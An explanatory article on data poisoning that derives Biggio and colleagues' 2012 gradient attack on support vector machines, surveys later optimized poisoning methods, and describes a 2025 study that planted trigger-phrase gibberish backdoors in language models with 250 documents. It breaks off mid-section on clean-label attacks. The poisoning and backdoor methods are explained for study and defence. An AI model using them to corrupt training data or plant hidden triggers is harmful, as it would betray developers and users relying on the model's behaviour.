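# Optimized poisoning of support vector machines and simple trigger poisoning of language models

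## Poisoning, backdoors and what an attacker is assumed to know

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers have studied these attacks since the mid-2000s, at first on spam filters and network intrusion detectors and more recently on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The early methods look very different from the recent ones.

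Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a small classifier that told one handwritten digit from another, such as 7s from 1s. They added one mislabelled image to its 100 training images, having used the training data and learning algorithm to calculate how to adjust the image's pixels. In the runs they show, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of up to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with 250 documents that each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. These documents could be written without computing anything from the model, and the trained models produced gibberish when the phrase appeared in a prompt.

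### Classifiers and support vector machines

A training set is a collection of examples, each paired with the right answer. For the digit classifier, an example x is an image of 28 × 28 pixels, represented as a list of 784 brightness values (its features), and the answer y (its label) is +1 for one digit and −1 for the other. A loss is a function that measures how wrong a prediction is. Training searches for the model settings, called parameters, that make the total loss over the training set small, usually with an added penalty on complicated models, called regularization. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, note that this procedure assumes stationarity, meaning that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Anyone who can write some of the training examples can break that assumption.

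A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and predicts the class from the sign of the total: f(x) = sign(w·x + b). The points where w·x + b = 0 form a flat surface between the two classes. The weights w set the surface's orientation, and b shifts it.

Many flat surfaces may separate the same two clouds of points. A support vector machine (SVM) picks the one that lies farthest from the nearest training points, and the distance to those points is the margin. Real data seldom separate cleanly, so the usual version lets some points fall inside the margin or on the wrong side, at a price. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write the training problem as follows:

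minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i.

The margin has width 1/‖w‖, so minimizing the first term widens it. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the margin. At the solution, ξᵢ equals max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)), which is called the hinge loss. The regularization constant C sets the weight of the slack term relative to the first term. A large C penalizes each violation heavily, so the boundary moves to fit individual points, while a small C allows a wider margin but leaves a few examples inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary.

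The SVM's weights are a sum over the training points, w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where every αᵢ lies between 0 and C. A point beyond the margin has αᵢ = 0, and removing it would not move the boundary. The points with nonzero αᵢ, which lie on the margin or violate it, are called support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. (The 2014 chapter uses that name only for points exactly on the margin and calls the violators error vectors.) An injected point therefore has no effect unless it ends up with a nonzero α. Its direct contribution to w is at most C times its length, but it also affects w indirectly, because the α values of the other support vectors adjust to compensate. The 2012 attack works by predicting that adjustment.

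The SVM solution depends on the training points only through their inner products xᵢ·xⱼ. Replacing the inner product with a kernel, a function κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) that acts as an inner product in a richer feature space, lets the SVM learn a curved boundary in the original space. The common RBF kernel decreases with the distance between two points. The 2012 attack also works with kernels because it needs only the rate at which κ changes as the attacker moves the injected point. It produces an actual image, whereas earlier attacks on nonlinear learners produced only a point in feature space, and the attacker had no practical way to construct an input matching that point.

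### How language models train

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the developer starts with random parameters and adjusts them on a very large corpus, mostly from the public web, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. Souly and colleagues followed a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as instructions paired with good answers. Post-training covers the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. It includes supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences between answers. Researchers have planted backdoors at all of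 these stages.

A language model's pretraining corpus needs no separate labeling, because each token is the right answer for the tokens before it. Whoever writes a document therefore also writes its labels. Controlling the labels is harder when attacking a classifier, and Biggio and colleagues named this as an important practical limitation of their 2012 attack. A spammer can send any message to a filter, but the filter's users decide whether to mark it as spam.

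### Errors everywhere, or a behaviour on cue

The digit attack is indiscriminate poisoning, which the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines as manipulating part of the training data to maximize the model's error on clean test inputs. It is also called an availability attack, because the owner of a filter will switch it off if it errs often enough. The attack on language models plants a backdoor, a behaviour that the poisoned model shows only when a trigger is present. The payload is the output or action that the trigger should bring about. The survey also describes targeted poisoning, in which the attacker makes the model misclassify particular clean inputs without a trigger.

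An indiscriminate attacker wants ordinary performance to drop, but a backdoor attacker wants to avoid this because it might lead the developer to look for a cause. Souly and colleagues therefore require their poisoned models to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Researchers measure an indiscriminate attack by test error. For a backdoor, they typically measure both the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload) and performance on clean inputs.

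This makes it risky to conclude from one image and 250 documents which system is easier to poison. Which attack is smaller also depends on the unit. The digit attack has a far lower poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, but a much higher poison rate, their share of the training data. One image in 101 is about 1%, whereas the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

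Souly and colleagues call their gibberish payload a denial-of-service attack, which can mislead because security researchers normally associate that term with availability. The service fails only for prompts that contain the trigger, so the attack is still a backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies SVM poisoning as an availability attack and backdoor poisoning as an integrity attack, meaning one that makes a system produce outputs the adversary has chosen.

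The vocabulary of poisoning was developed for classifiers, and Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that it fits generative models imperfectly. A classifier can only get a label wrong, but a language model might insert one chosen word or work an insult into an otherwise reasonable answer. The division between targeted and untargeted errors does not cover such cases. They also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. Both of the opening examples are data poisoning because the victim does the training.

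### Goal, capability and knowledge

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed the first version of the taxonomy that most later work uses. It sorts attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe a finished model. The second, specificity, ranges from attacks on a single chosen input to attacks on any input. The third, security violation, is whether the attack violates integrity or availability. In 2010, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues extended the taxonomy in *The security of machine learning* and applied it to SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter.

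Both papers assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, rather than treating knowledge as one of the axes. The 2010 paper adds that in many cases the attacker also has partial or complete information about the training set. These assumptions follow a long-standing practice in computer security of erring towards overestimating the attacker, because a defence that relies on keeping the algorithm secret fails once someone learns it.

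Later work describes an attacker by goal, capability and knowledge. The distinctions in the previous section concern the goal. Capability is what the attacker can change, and how much of it. Barreno and colleagues single out the fraction of the training data the attacker controls as an important limit, and control over labels is another. Some domains add further constraints. For example, a pixel value must stay within its range, and malware must still run after the attacker has edited it. Unlike indiscriminate poisoning, a backdoor attack also requires someone to put the trigger into the model's input after deployment. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. That may be slightly too strong, since Fendley and colleagues allow for attacks whose "trigger" is a property that some inputs already have, such as a political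 subject.

Knowledge got its own list of components in the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues, who counted five, including feedback from the deployed classifier. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, reduced the list to four:

- the training data
- the feature set, meaning the form in which examples reach the learner
- the learning algorithm, together with the objective that it minimizes
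- the trained parameters

A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker knows some of them, typically the features and the kind of algorithm, and uses surrogates for the rest. The attacker replaces the victim's data with a dataset from a similar source, and the victim's model with a model trained on that dataset. A black-box attacker has no direct knowledge of any of the four. Cinà and colleagues instead split knowledge into training data, model and test data, and they classify an attack that uses a surrogate as black-box, where Biggio and Roli would often call it grey-box.

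Biggio and Roli also warn against taking "zero knowledge" literally. An attacker who knows that a network classifies animals also knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. Similarly, someone who writes a poisoned document for a language model can at least use the knowledge that the model trains on text and learns to continue it.

In a poisoning attack, the fourth component, the victim's final parameters, does not exist yet when the attacker prepares the poison. This hardly matters for an SVM, because its training problem is convex, and an attacker with the data, the features and the algorithm can solve it and obtain the same boundary as the victim. But a large neural network starts from random parameters and takes its data in a random order, so even a complete description of the training recipe would not determine its final parameters.

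Under this scheme, the digit attack was white-box. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training data because they wanted a worst-case analysis. They called the assumption generally unrealistic and suggested using a surrogate dataset from the same distribution in real settings. Their paper therefore shows how much damage an attacker with full knowledge can do, but not how little knowledge would have been enough. Souly and colleagues instead specify what their attacker can change, a fixed number of training examples, and their recipe for the documents uses nothing about the victim's parameters. Some of the apparent fall in required knowledge between 2012 and 2025 comes from this difference in what the researchers set out to show.

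### Four combinations

In an optimized attack, the attacker chooses the poison by calculating its effect on the model that will train on it. Stated in full, this is a bilevel optimization problem, because the outer search over possible poison has the victim's entire training run nested inside it. A simple attack skips this calculation. Both kinds of attack exist for support vector machines and for language models.

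The 2012 paper also includes a simple attack on an SVM. Biggio and colleagues began each run by copying an image from one class and flipping its label, so the error at the first step is the effect of a plain label flip, which they used as the baseline for their method. In *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), Cinà, Biggio and colleagues poisoned linear SVMs without solving the bilevel problem. Their heuristic still climbs a gradient, but of an estimate of the data's density, and it involves no retraining of the victim. For optimized poisoning of a language model, Souly and colleagues cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who used gradients to craft training text that teaches a model how to respond to a particular prompt that never appears in the corpus.

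| | Support vector machine (indiscriminate poisoning) | Language model (backdoor) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | Biggio and colleagues, 2012: one image computed by gradient ascent | Bouaziz and colleagues, 2025: training text computed with gradients |
| Simple | Random label flips; Cinà and colleagues, 2021, without the bilevel problem | Souly and colleagues, 2025: documents that pair a trigger with gibberish |

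Judging by publication dates, neither optimized nor simple poisoning replaced the other. A 2012 paper included both label flips and gradient ascent, and a heuristic for SVMs that needs less computation came nine years after the more computationally intensive method. With language models, the simple method came first. Zhang and colleagues introduced the gibberish backdoor in 2024, a year before Bouaziz and colleagues applied gradient-based methods to pretraining text.

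## How the 2012 attack on support vector machines computes a poisoned point

The 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues starts with one mislabelled training point and repeatedly moves it in the direction that most damages the retrained SVM. Most of the paper's mathematics is for finding that direction. A training image affects how the SVM classifies other images only by changing the boundary learned in training, so the attacker needs to know how that boundary would shift if one pixel of the poisoned image became slightly darker or lighter.

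### The attacker's problem

The attacker has the victim's training data and also draws a validation set, a separate collection of correctly labelled examples from the same distribution. The aim is to find one extra training point (x_c, y_c) that makes the SVM do as badly as possible on the validation set. The attacker chooses the label y_c at the start and keeps it, so only the image x_c changes during the search. Written as a bilevel optimization problem:

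maximize over x_c: L = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ(w\*·xₖ + b\*)), where k runs over the validation examples

subject to: w\* and b\* solve the SVM training problem on the clean training data plus (x_c, y_c).

L is the total hinge loss on the validation set. It depends on x_c only through w\* and b\*, the results of the inner problem. The attacker maximizes the hinge loss instead of the number of errors because the number of errors changes only when a validation example crosses the boundary. Most small moves of x_c leave it unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to move x_c. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues explain that the attacker uses a separate validation set in order to raise the error on new inputs, and not only on the training data.

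The search then runs as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean training data.
2. Copy a point from the class under attack and flip its label. To attack the 7s in a 7-versus-1 classifier, for example, take an image of a 7 and label it 1.
3. Retrain the SVM with this point included.
4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to x_c, meaning the rate at which L would change as each pixel changes.
5. Move x_c a small fixed distance in the direction of the gradient.
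6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until L rises by less than a set threshold.

The 2012 method computes the gradient in step 4 from a single trained SVM by solving a small set of linear equations. This gives the rate at which L changes with each of the 784 pixels. An attacker could also estimate these rates by changing one pixel slightly, retraining and measuring L again, but that would take 784 retrainings for every step. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) notes that black-box search of the bilevel problem needs too much computation, which is why earlier attacks used gradients.

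### An illustration with one feature

The following simplified calculation, which is not from the 2012 paper, shows how this is possible. It uses least squares instead of an SVM and a single number instead of an image.

Suppose there are ten clean training points, each at x = +1 or x = −1, with the label y equal to x. The learner predicts y as wx, with no intercept, and chooses the w that minimizes Σ(y − wx)². The solution is w = Σxy / Σx² = 10/10 = 1, which fits every point perfectly. The attacker now adds one point at position x with the label −1, and the trained weight becomes

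w = (10 − x) / (10 + x²).

| Position of the poisoned point | Trained weight w | Clean points with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a plain label flip) | 0.82 | none |
| 5 | 0.14 | none |
| 10 | 0 | undecided |
| 20.5 | −0.024 | all ten |
| 100 | −0.009 | all ten |

The weight is lowest, at about −0.024, when x is near 20.5. Beyond that value the poisoned point becomes less effective, because a very small negative weight is enough to fit a distant point. The table also shows why an attacker would use gradient ascent on a loss instead of an error count. The squared error on the clean points rises steadily as x goes from 1 to 20.5, but the number of sign errors stays at zero until x reaches 10 and then jumps to ten.

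In this example the attacker can read the best position off a formula for w. An SVM has no such formula, but there is another way to get the gradient that carries over. Training always stops at a w that satisfies

w(10 + x²) − (10 − x) = 0.

If x moves slightly and the learner retrains, the new w must satisfy the same condition. Differentiating the condition with respect to x gives

dw/dx = −(1 + 2wx) / (10 + x²).

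At x = 1, the weight w is 0.82 and its rate of change with respect to x is −0.24, so moving the point to the right lowers the weight. The attacker learns this without retraining by using implicit differentiation, which finds how a solution changes by using the equation it satisfies.

The calculation also shows what the attacker has to know. Let A be the sum of xy over the clean data, and let B be the sum of x² plus any ridge penalty (a form of regularization that adds a multiple of w² to the learner's objective). For positive A and a poisoned label of −1, the best position is

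x = A + √(A² + B).

A depends on the victim's data, and B depends on both the data and the learner. In this example, the number of clean points matters more than the ridge penalty. A penalty of 10 would move the best position only from 20.5 to 21.0, but if the victim had 100 clean points instead of ten, a poisoned point at 20.5 would leave w at 0.15 and cause no errors. Overestimating the number of clean points weakens the attack less than underestimating it. An attacker who prepared for 100 points would choose x = 200.5, which would still make w slightly negative if there were only ten.

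Two other features of the example also apply to the SVM. If the victim rejects any x outside the range from −1 to +1, the attacker's best available position is x = 1, and optimization adds nothing beyond the label flip. The result also depends on the starting point. From x = −2, gradient ascent moves left, and w falls towards zero without ever becoming negative. Gradient ascent can therefore miss a better solution elsewhere.

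### Differentiating a trained SVM

An SVM solution must satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the conditions for a solution to a constrained optimization problem. Because SVM training is convex, any solution that meets them is a global optimum. Let gᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1, which is positive for an example beyond the margin and negative for one that violates it. The KKT conditions divide the training points into three groups according to gᵢ and the coefficient αᵢ.

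| Group | Position | Coefficient α | Response to a very small move of the poisoned point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | Beyond the margin, gᵢ > 0 | 0 | α stays at 0 |
| Margin support vectors | On the margin, gᵢ = 0 | Between 0 and C | α adjusts to keep gᵢ at 0 |
| Error support vectors | Inside the margin or on the wrong side, gᵢ < 0 | C | α stays at C |

There is one further condition, Σyᵢαᵢ = 0, which requires the coefficients of the two classes to balance.

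A mislabelled point deep on the wrong side of the boundary is an error support vector, so its coefficient α_c sits at the maximum, C. When the attacker moves it slightly, the only quantities that can respond are the coefficients of the margin support vectors and the constant b. They must change in such a way that every margin support vector stays exactly on the margin and the classes stay in balance. Write Qᵢⱼ for yᵢyⱼκ(xᵢ, xⱼ), where κ is the kernel, and let the subscript s stand for the margin support vectors. Differentiating the two requirements with respect to one feature of x_c gives

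Q_ss ∂α_s + α_c ∂Q_sc + y_s ∂b = 0

y_s · ∂α_s = 0.

These equations are linear in the unknowns ∂α_s and ∂b. There is one unknown for each margin support vector and one for b, and there are as many equations as unknowns. The matrix on the left is the same for every pixel, so the attacker inverts it once and reuses the inverse for all 784 pixels.

The remaining step is to find what the change does to the validation set. For a validation example k, the change in gₖ is

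∂gₖ = α_c ∂Q_kc + Q_ks ∂α_s + yₖ ∂b.

The first term is the direct effect of moving the poisoned point, and the other two are the effect of the rest of the SVM changing in response. Since a violating example contributes −gₖ to the hinge loss, the gradient of L is −Σ∂gₖ, summed over the validation examples with gₖ < 0. The final formula in the 2012 paper lacks this minus sign, as does the version in the 2014 chapter, so following either as printed would move the point in a direction that lowers L. The reported losses rise, so the error is presumably in the printed formula and not in the code. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula with explicit signs.

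With a linear kernel, the direct effect pulls the poisoned point towards the attacked class and away from the other class, counting only validation examples with a positive loss. The poisoned point carries the wrong label, so the more it resembles the examples of the attacked class, the more it lowers their scores. The reaction terms then correct this direction to account for the margin support vectors, which partly compensate for the poison.

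The same method works for any learner with a smooth, convex training objective. Muñoz-González and colleagues write the general gradient as

∇L = −(∇ₓ∇_w T)(∇²_w T)⁻¹ ∇_w L,

where T is the learner's training objective and L depends on x only through the trained parameters w. In the least-squares example, the first factor is proportional to 1 + 2wx and the second to 10 + x². *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) places the SVM attack alongside attacks based on influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how a model's parameters change when one training point changes slightly.

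*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) proves that, for an SVM, replacing the inner training problem with its KKT conditions gives a single-level problem with the same global optima as the bilevel one. That paper uses the result defensively, to certify that poisoning cannot change a prediction. The 2012 attack uses the conditions only to compute a slope, so it is not guaranteed to reach a global optimum.

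### Why the three groups must stay fixed

The linear equations hold only while every training point stays in its group. If moving x_c raises a margin support vector's coefficient to C, that point becomes an error support vector. Its coefficient can rise no further, so it is no longer an unknown, and the gradient computed from the old equations is wrong from then on. The gradient also becomes wrong if the margin shifts to reach a reserve point, because that point's coefficient can now vary and the old equations do not include it.

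The attack's account of these changes comes from Cauwenberghs and Poggio. Their paper *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* showed how to add one example to a trained SVM without starting again. The method gives the new example a coefficient of zero and raises it gradually, while the margin support vectors adjust to keep the KKT conditions true. After each increase, the algorithm checks whether any coefficient has reached 0 or C and whether any other point has reached the margin. If so, it updates the groups and continues. The process ends after a finite number of steps and gives the same solution as full retraining.

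In that method, the new example stays fixed while its coefficient grows, and the algorithm can calculate exactly how far the coefficient can go before a point changes groups. In the poisoning attack, the example itself moves through 784 dimensions, and Biggio and colleagues found it difficult to determine the largest safe step. Gradient ascent usually handles this with a line search, which tries several distances along the chosen direction and keeps the best. They chose a small constant step instead, because updating the SVM after a long move could require too much computation. After each step they recomputed the solution with the incremental method, which also put every point back in its correct group. Later work relaxed this restriction. The 2014 chapter allows full retraining at each step if the attacker has enough computing power, and Demontis and colleagues used a line search with up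 to 20 trials per update.

The poisoned point x_c can also change groups during the search. If it moves far enough into the class whose label it carries, it becomes a reserve point, which the SVM classifies correctly and beyond the margin, so it no longer affects the trained model. α_c then falls to zero, and because every term in the gradient is proportional to α_c, the gradient vanishes and the search stops. Biggio and colleagues therefore recommend starting well away from that region, and a copied point with a flipped label is usually far enough away. Demontis and colleagues add that α_c tends to be larger when the victim regularizes weakly, which gives the attacker a larger gradient to follow.

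### What changes with the kernel

Switching kernels means replacing one expression in the gradient, the rate at which the kernel changes as the poisoned point moves:

- For the linear kernel, xᵢ·x_c, the rate is xᵢ.
- For the polynomial kernel, (xᵢ·x_c + R)ᵖ, it is p(xᵢ·x_c + R)ᵖ⁻¹xᵢ.
- For the RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²), it is 2γκ(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c).

Of the three kernels, only the linear one has a rate that does not depend on the poisoned point's position. For the other two, Biggio and colleagues evaluate the rate at the point's previous position, an approximation that also requires small steps.

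The kernel affects how far the poisoned point moves. An RBF kernel falls almost to zero at long distances, so a point far from the data has almost no influence on the examples there, and the best positions lie near the data. With a linear kernel, the point's influence grows with its distance from the origin, and the loss can keep rising as the point moves away, so the attacker has to limit the distance. The 2012 algorithm stops when the point gets too far from the training data. The 2014 version sets a lower and an upper bound for each feature and moves any point outside these bounds back to the boundary.

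### The experiments

Biggio and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two features, where they could check the search against an exhaustive map. The two classes were Gaussian, centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. They drew 25 training points and 500 validation points per class and set C to 1. To make the map, they trained a separate SVM for each position of the poisoned point across a square from −5 to 5 on each axis, and recorded the hinge loss and the classification error. The maps of the two measures had similar shapes, which supports using hinge loss as a stand-in for classification error.

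With the linear kernel, the search ended in a corner of the box from −4 to 4 the researchers had imposed, as expected when the loss has no upper limit. With the RBF kernel, it stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss. That point also gave the highest classification error in the mapped area, although Biggio and colleagues describe this as incidental.

The second set of experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a classifier for each of three pairs of digits, 7 versus 1, 9 versus 8 and 4 versus 0, with a linear kernel and C = 1. They used 100 training images and 500 validation images for each classifier and measured the error on MNIST's test images. In the runs shown, the search raised the test error well above what flipping the label alone produced, up to the 15–20% mentioned earlier.

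The finished images still look like digits, but they also partly resemble the class whose label they carry. The lower part of the 7 straightens and begins to resemble a 1, the bottom of the 9 becomes rounder like an 8, and the 4 gains a ring of noise that makes it look more like a 0. One possible reason the 7 changes this way, despite the pull towards the attacked class, is that the 7s with a positive loss, which do the pulling, include many that already resemble 1s.

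The single-point results come from runs that the 2012 paper describes as exemplary. In the 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues add that they ran the search five times for each pair, from different starting images, and kept the best result. The same work includes a second experiment in which they added several poisoned images one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over many random training sets. The error grew steadily with the share of poisoned images, but it reached 15–20% only when they made up at least 4–6% of the training data, or roughly four to six images in a training set of about 100. These averages are a better guide to what a typical attempt achieves, because the single-point results reflect favourable starting images.

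The results also varied widely between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small training and validation sets. One image among 100 has a large share of the total influence on the boundary, although the limits on coefficients and pixel values still cap its direct effect. With a training set of thousands of digits, an attacker would probably need many more poisoned images to do the same damage, but the 2012 experiments do not test this.

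The error was generally higher on the validation set than on the test set. The 2012 paper attributes this to the validation set's smaller size. A better explanation, from Muñoz-González and colleagues, is that the attacker optimizes the poison against those particular validation examples, so the poison partly overfits them. This makes the test error the more reliable measure of the attack's effect.

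### Full knowledge and worst cases

Almost every quantity in the gradient comes from something the attacker is assumed to know. The training data and C determine which points are margin support vectors and their coefficients. The kernel and the KKT conditions come from the learning algorithm, and the feature set determines what the attacker can adjust. The exception is the validation examples, which can be any sample from the same distribution.

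Biggio and colleagues justify assuming this much knowledge as a worst-case analysis, and in the 2014 chapter they write that it allows them to compute the maximum error rate an attacker can inflict. The method does not quite support this claim. Gradient ascent finds a local maximum that depends on the starting image, as the five restarts show. It also optimizes several poisoned points one at a time, when choosing them jointly might do more damage. A fully informed attacker could therefore do at least as much damage as the experiments report, and possibly more.

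Finding the true maximum is hard even for simpler learners. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) reports that commercial solvers reached the optimum only on a toy problem with one poisoned sample and at most two numerical and two categorical features. For logistic regression, another linear classifier, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) improves the computed limits on how much damage poison can do, but it is still difficult to prove that a particular attack is the best possible.

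Besides control over the label, the attacker needs a way to turn the computed features back into a real object. This is trivial for digits, because the features are the pixels. A spam filter might instead count words after several stages of cleaning, so the attacker would have to write an email that produces the ideal counts. The 2012 paper leaves this problem open.

An attacker without the training data would need a surrogate dataset. For example, someone attacking a network intrusion detector could record traffic on the network, train an SVM on it and compute the poison against that SVM. In the least-squares example, the attacker would estimate A and B from a sample, and the attack would work better the closer the estimates were. Neither the 2012 paper nor the 2014 chapter tests poison computed this way, but later researchers did.

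## Extending optimized poisoning to unknown targets and neural networks

The 2012 attack computed its gradient from the victim's training data and a set of equations that hold exactly once an SVM has finished training. Most real attackers would not have that data. Neural networks also lack such convenient equations. Their training problem is not convex, developers usually stop training before it reaches an exact minimum, and the linear algebra takes a great deal of computation when a model has hundreds of thousands of parameters. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers partly overcame both obstacles, mostly for image classifiers that are small by current standards.

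### Optimality conditions beyond the SVM

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) describes a broad class of learners for which an attacker can still make progress. Like the 2012 attack, the method replaces the inner training problem with the learner's KKT conditions. This requires a convex learner and data that the attacker can change continuously. Mei and Zhu also assume that the attacker fully knows the learning algorithm, which they call a strong assumption.

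Their attacker has a different goal from the one in 2012. Instead of raising the error, the attacker picks a weight vector w\* that the victim should end up with, and edits the features of existing training examples to produce it. For an SVM, the attacker minimizes

½‖w − w\*‖² + (λ/2)‖X − X₀‖²,

where X₀ holds the original features, X holds the edited ones, and λ sets the price of editing. In one experiment, Mei and Zhu edited data on 1,600 wines so that an SVM would rely almost entirely on alcohol content to predict quality. The optimized attack reached the target weights with an editing effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simple rule that moved each example to the nearest position consistent with those weights. When they made a logistic-regression spam filter ignore the word "credit", the figures were 232 and 390. Optimization therefore saved 28% and 41% of the effort, but for an attacker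 who could already edit every example in the training set.

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) returned to indiscriminate poisoning, this time of linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Regression targets are continuous, so the attacker can optimize them together with the features. On house prices, their best attack caused 6.83 times the squared error of a baseline attack adapted from earlier work. On medical records, with a poison rate of 20%, it changed the median patient's predicted dose of the blood thinner warfarin by 139%.

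They also tested a much faster attack, which draws random points with the same mean and covariance as the training data, rounds each feature to its minimum or maximum, and queries the model to choose the target value that gives the larger loss. It took about a tenth of a second on the house-price data, while the optimized attack took 337 seconds. The optimized attack usually did more damage, but the faster one performed similarly in two of the three ridge-regression tests and beat it by 11% in one test with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes many weights to zero.

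### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

Influence functions, the statistical tool mentioned in the previous section, offer another route to the same gradient. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the method to modern classifiers. If θ is the vector of trained parameters and L(z) is the loss on training example z, the rate at which θ changes as z gains weight is

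−H⁻¹∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how z pushes on the parameters. The inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, converts that push into a shift in the parameters. The shift is small where the training loss curves steeply, because the other examples limit how far the parameters move, and much larger for the same push where the loss is nearly flat.

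To find the effect on a test example, the attacker multiplies this shift by the gradient of the test loss, ∇L(z_test). The attacker then differentiates the result with respect to the training example's features to find how to edit them. Koh and Liang point out that, for continuous data, this gradient is mathematically equivalent to the one in the 2012 attack.

The inverse Hessian is the hardest part to compute. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples. A network with 450,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, would need about 200 billion entries, or roughly 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix. The attacker needs only one vector, H⁻¹∇L(z_test), and can approximate it by repeatedly multiplying H by trial vectors. For a single training example,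 each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The attacker can reuse the same vector for every training example.

This replaces retraining with a local estimate, which can be poor when the model changes a lot. In the least-squares example from the previous section, with ten clean points and a trained weight of 1, the influence formula predicts that adding a mislabelled point at x will change the weight to 1 − x(1 + x)/10. At x = 1 the prediction is 0.80, close to the true value of 0.82. At x = 5 it is −2, but the true value is 0.14. An attacker can limit the error by taking small steps and retraining after each one, as Koh and Liang did. The problem also grows with the number of poisoned points. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, note that the usual estimate can be inaccurate for a group of examples,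 because together they may change the parameters a lot.

The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex, smooth loss. Koh and Liang tested it on models that violate this assumption. On a convolutional network (a type of neural network for images) with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, the predicted and actual effects of removing examples still had a correlation of 0.86. On a linear SVM, the plain formula greatly overestimated the effects because the second derivative of the hinge loss does not reflect how close a point is to the margin. Replacing the hinge with a smooth approximation raised the correlation to 0.95. The 2012 attack avoids this problem by tracking which points lie on the margin.

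Koh and Liang then used influence functions for targeted poisoning of an image classifier that told dogs from fish. The classifier was trained on 1,800 images, and they separately attacked each of the 591 test images that the clean model classified correctly. Altering one training image per attack changed the prediction for 57% of these test images, altering two changed it for 77%, and altering ten changed it for all but one image.

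These results are impressive, but the setting favoured the attacker. Koh and Liang trained only the last layer of the network, so the victim was in effect fitting a logistic regression, which is a convex problem. They also required each altered image to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. This made the change invisible, but saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would have erased it. They expected the attack to become harder with more training examples.

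### Differentiating a shortened training run

In 2017, in work that also covered multiclass problems, Muñoz-González and colleagues dropped the requirement that training reach an exact minimum. Their method, back-gradient optimization, replaces the finished model with the result of a fixed number T of gradient-descent steps. Each step is a simple calculation of new weights from the previous ones, so the attacker can differentiate through the whole sequence, from the last step back to the first.

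Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the method recovers them during the backward pass by undoing each update. If training moved the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient and η the step size, the attacker adds ηg back. At each reversed step, the algorithm calculates how the poisoned point's effect on that update changed the final validation loss, and adds the result to a running total. Running time grows with the number of steps, T, and Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200.

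In tests on spam filters trained on 100 emails, a poison rate of 15% raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and the error of a network with ten hidden neurons to as much as 25%. For a linear classifier of all ten handwritten digits, a poison rate just under 6% almost doubled the error, and the optimized points did much more damage than random label flips.

Back-gradient optimization still requires the attacker to simulate training again after every update to the poison. This is practical for 100 emails and a few dozen steps, but a large network trains for far longer, and a faithful simulation would have to cover much of that training.

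### Matching gradients

In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues dropped the simulation. In their targeted attack, the attacker picks one image, such as a particular photograph of an otter, and tries to make the victim's network classify it as a dog. The attacker may slightly alter a small share of the training images, usually less than 1%, but must leave their labels correct. This is called a clean-label attack, and a person checking the data would see dogs labelled as dogs.

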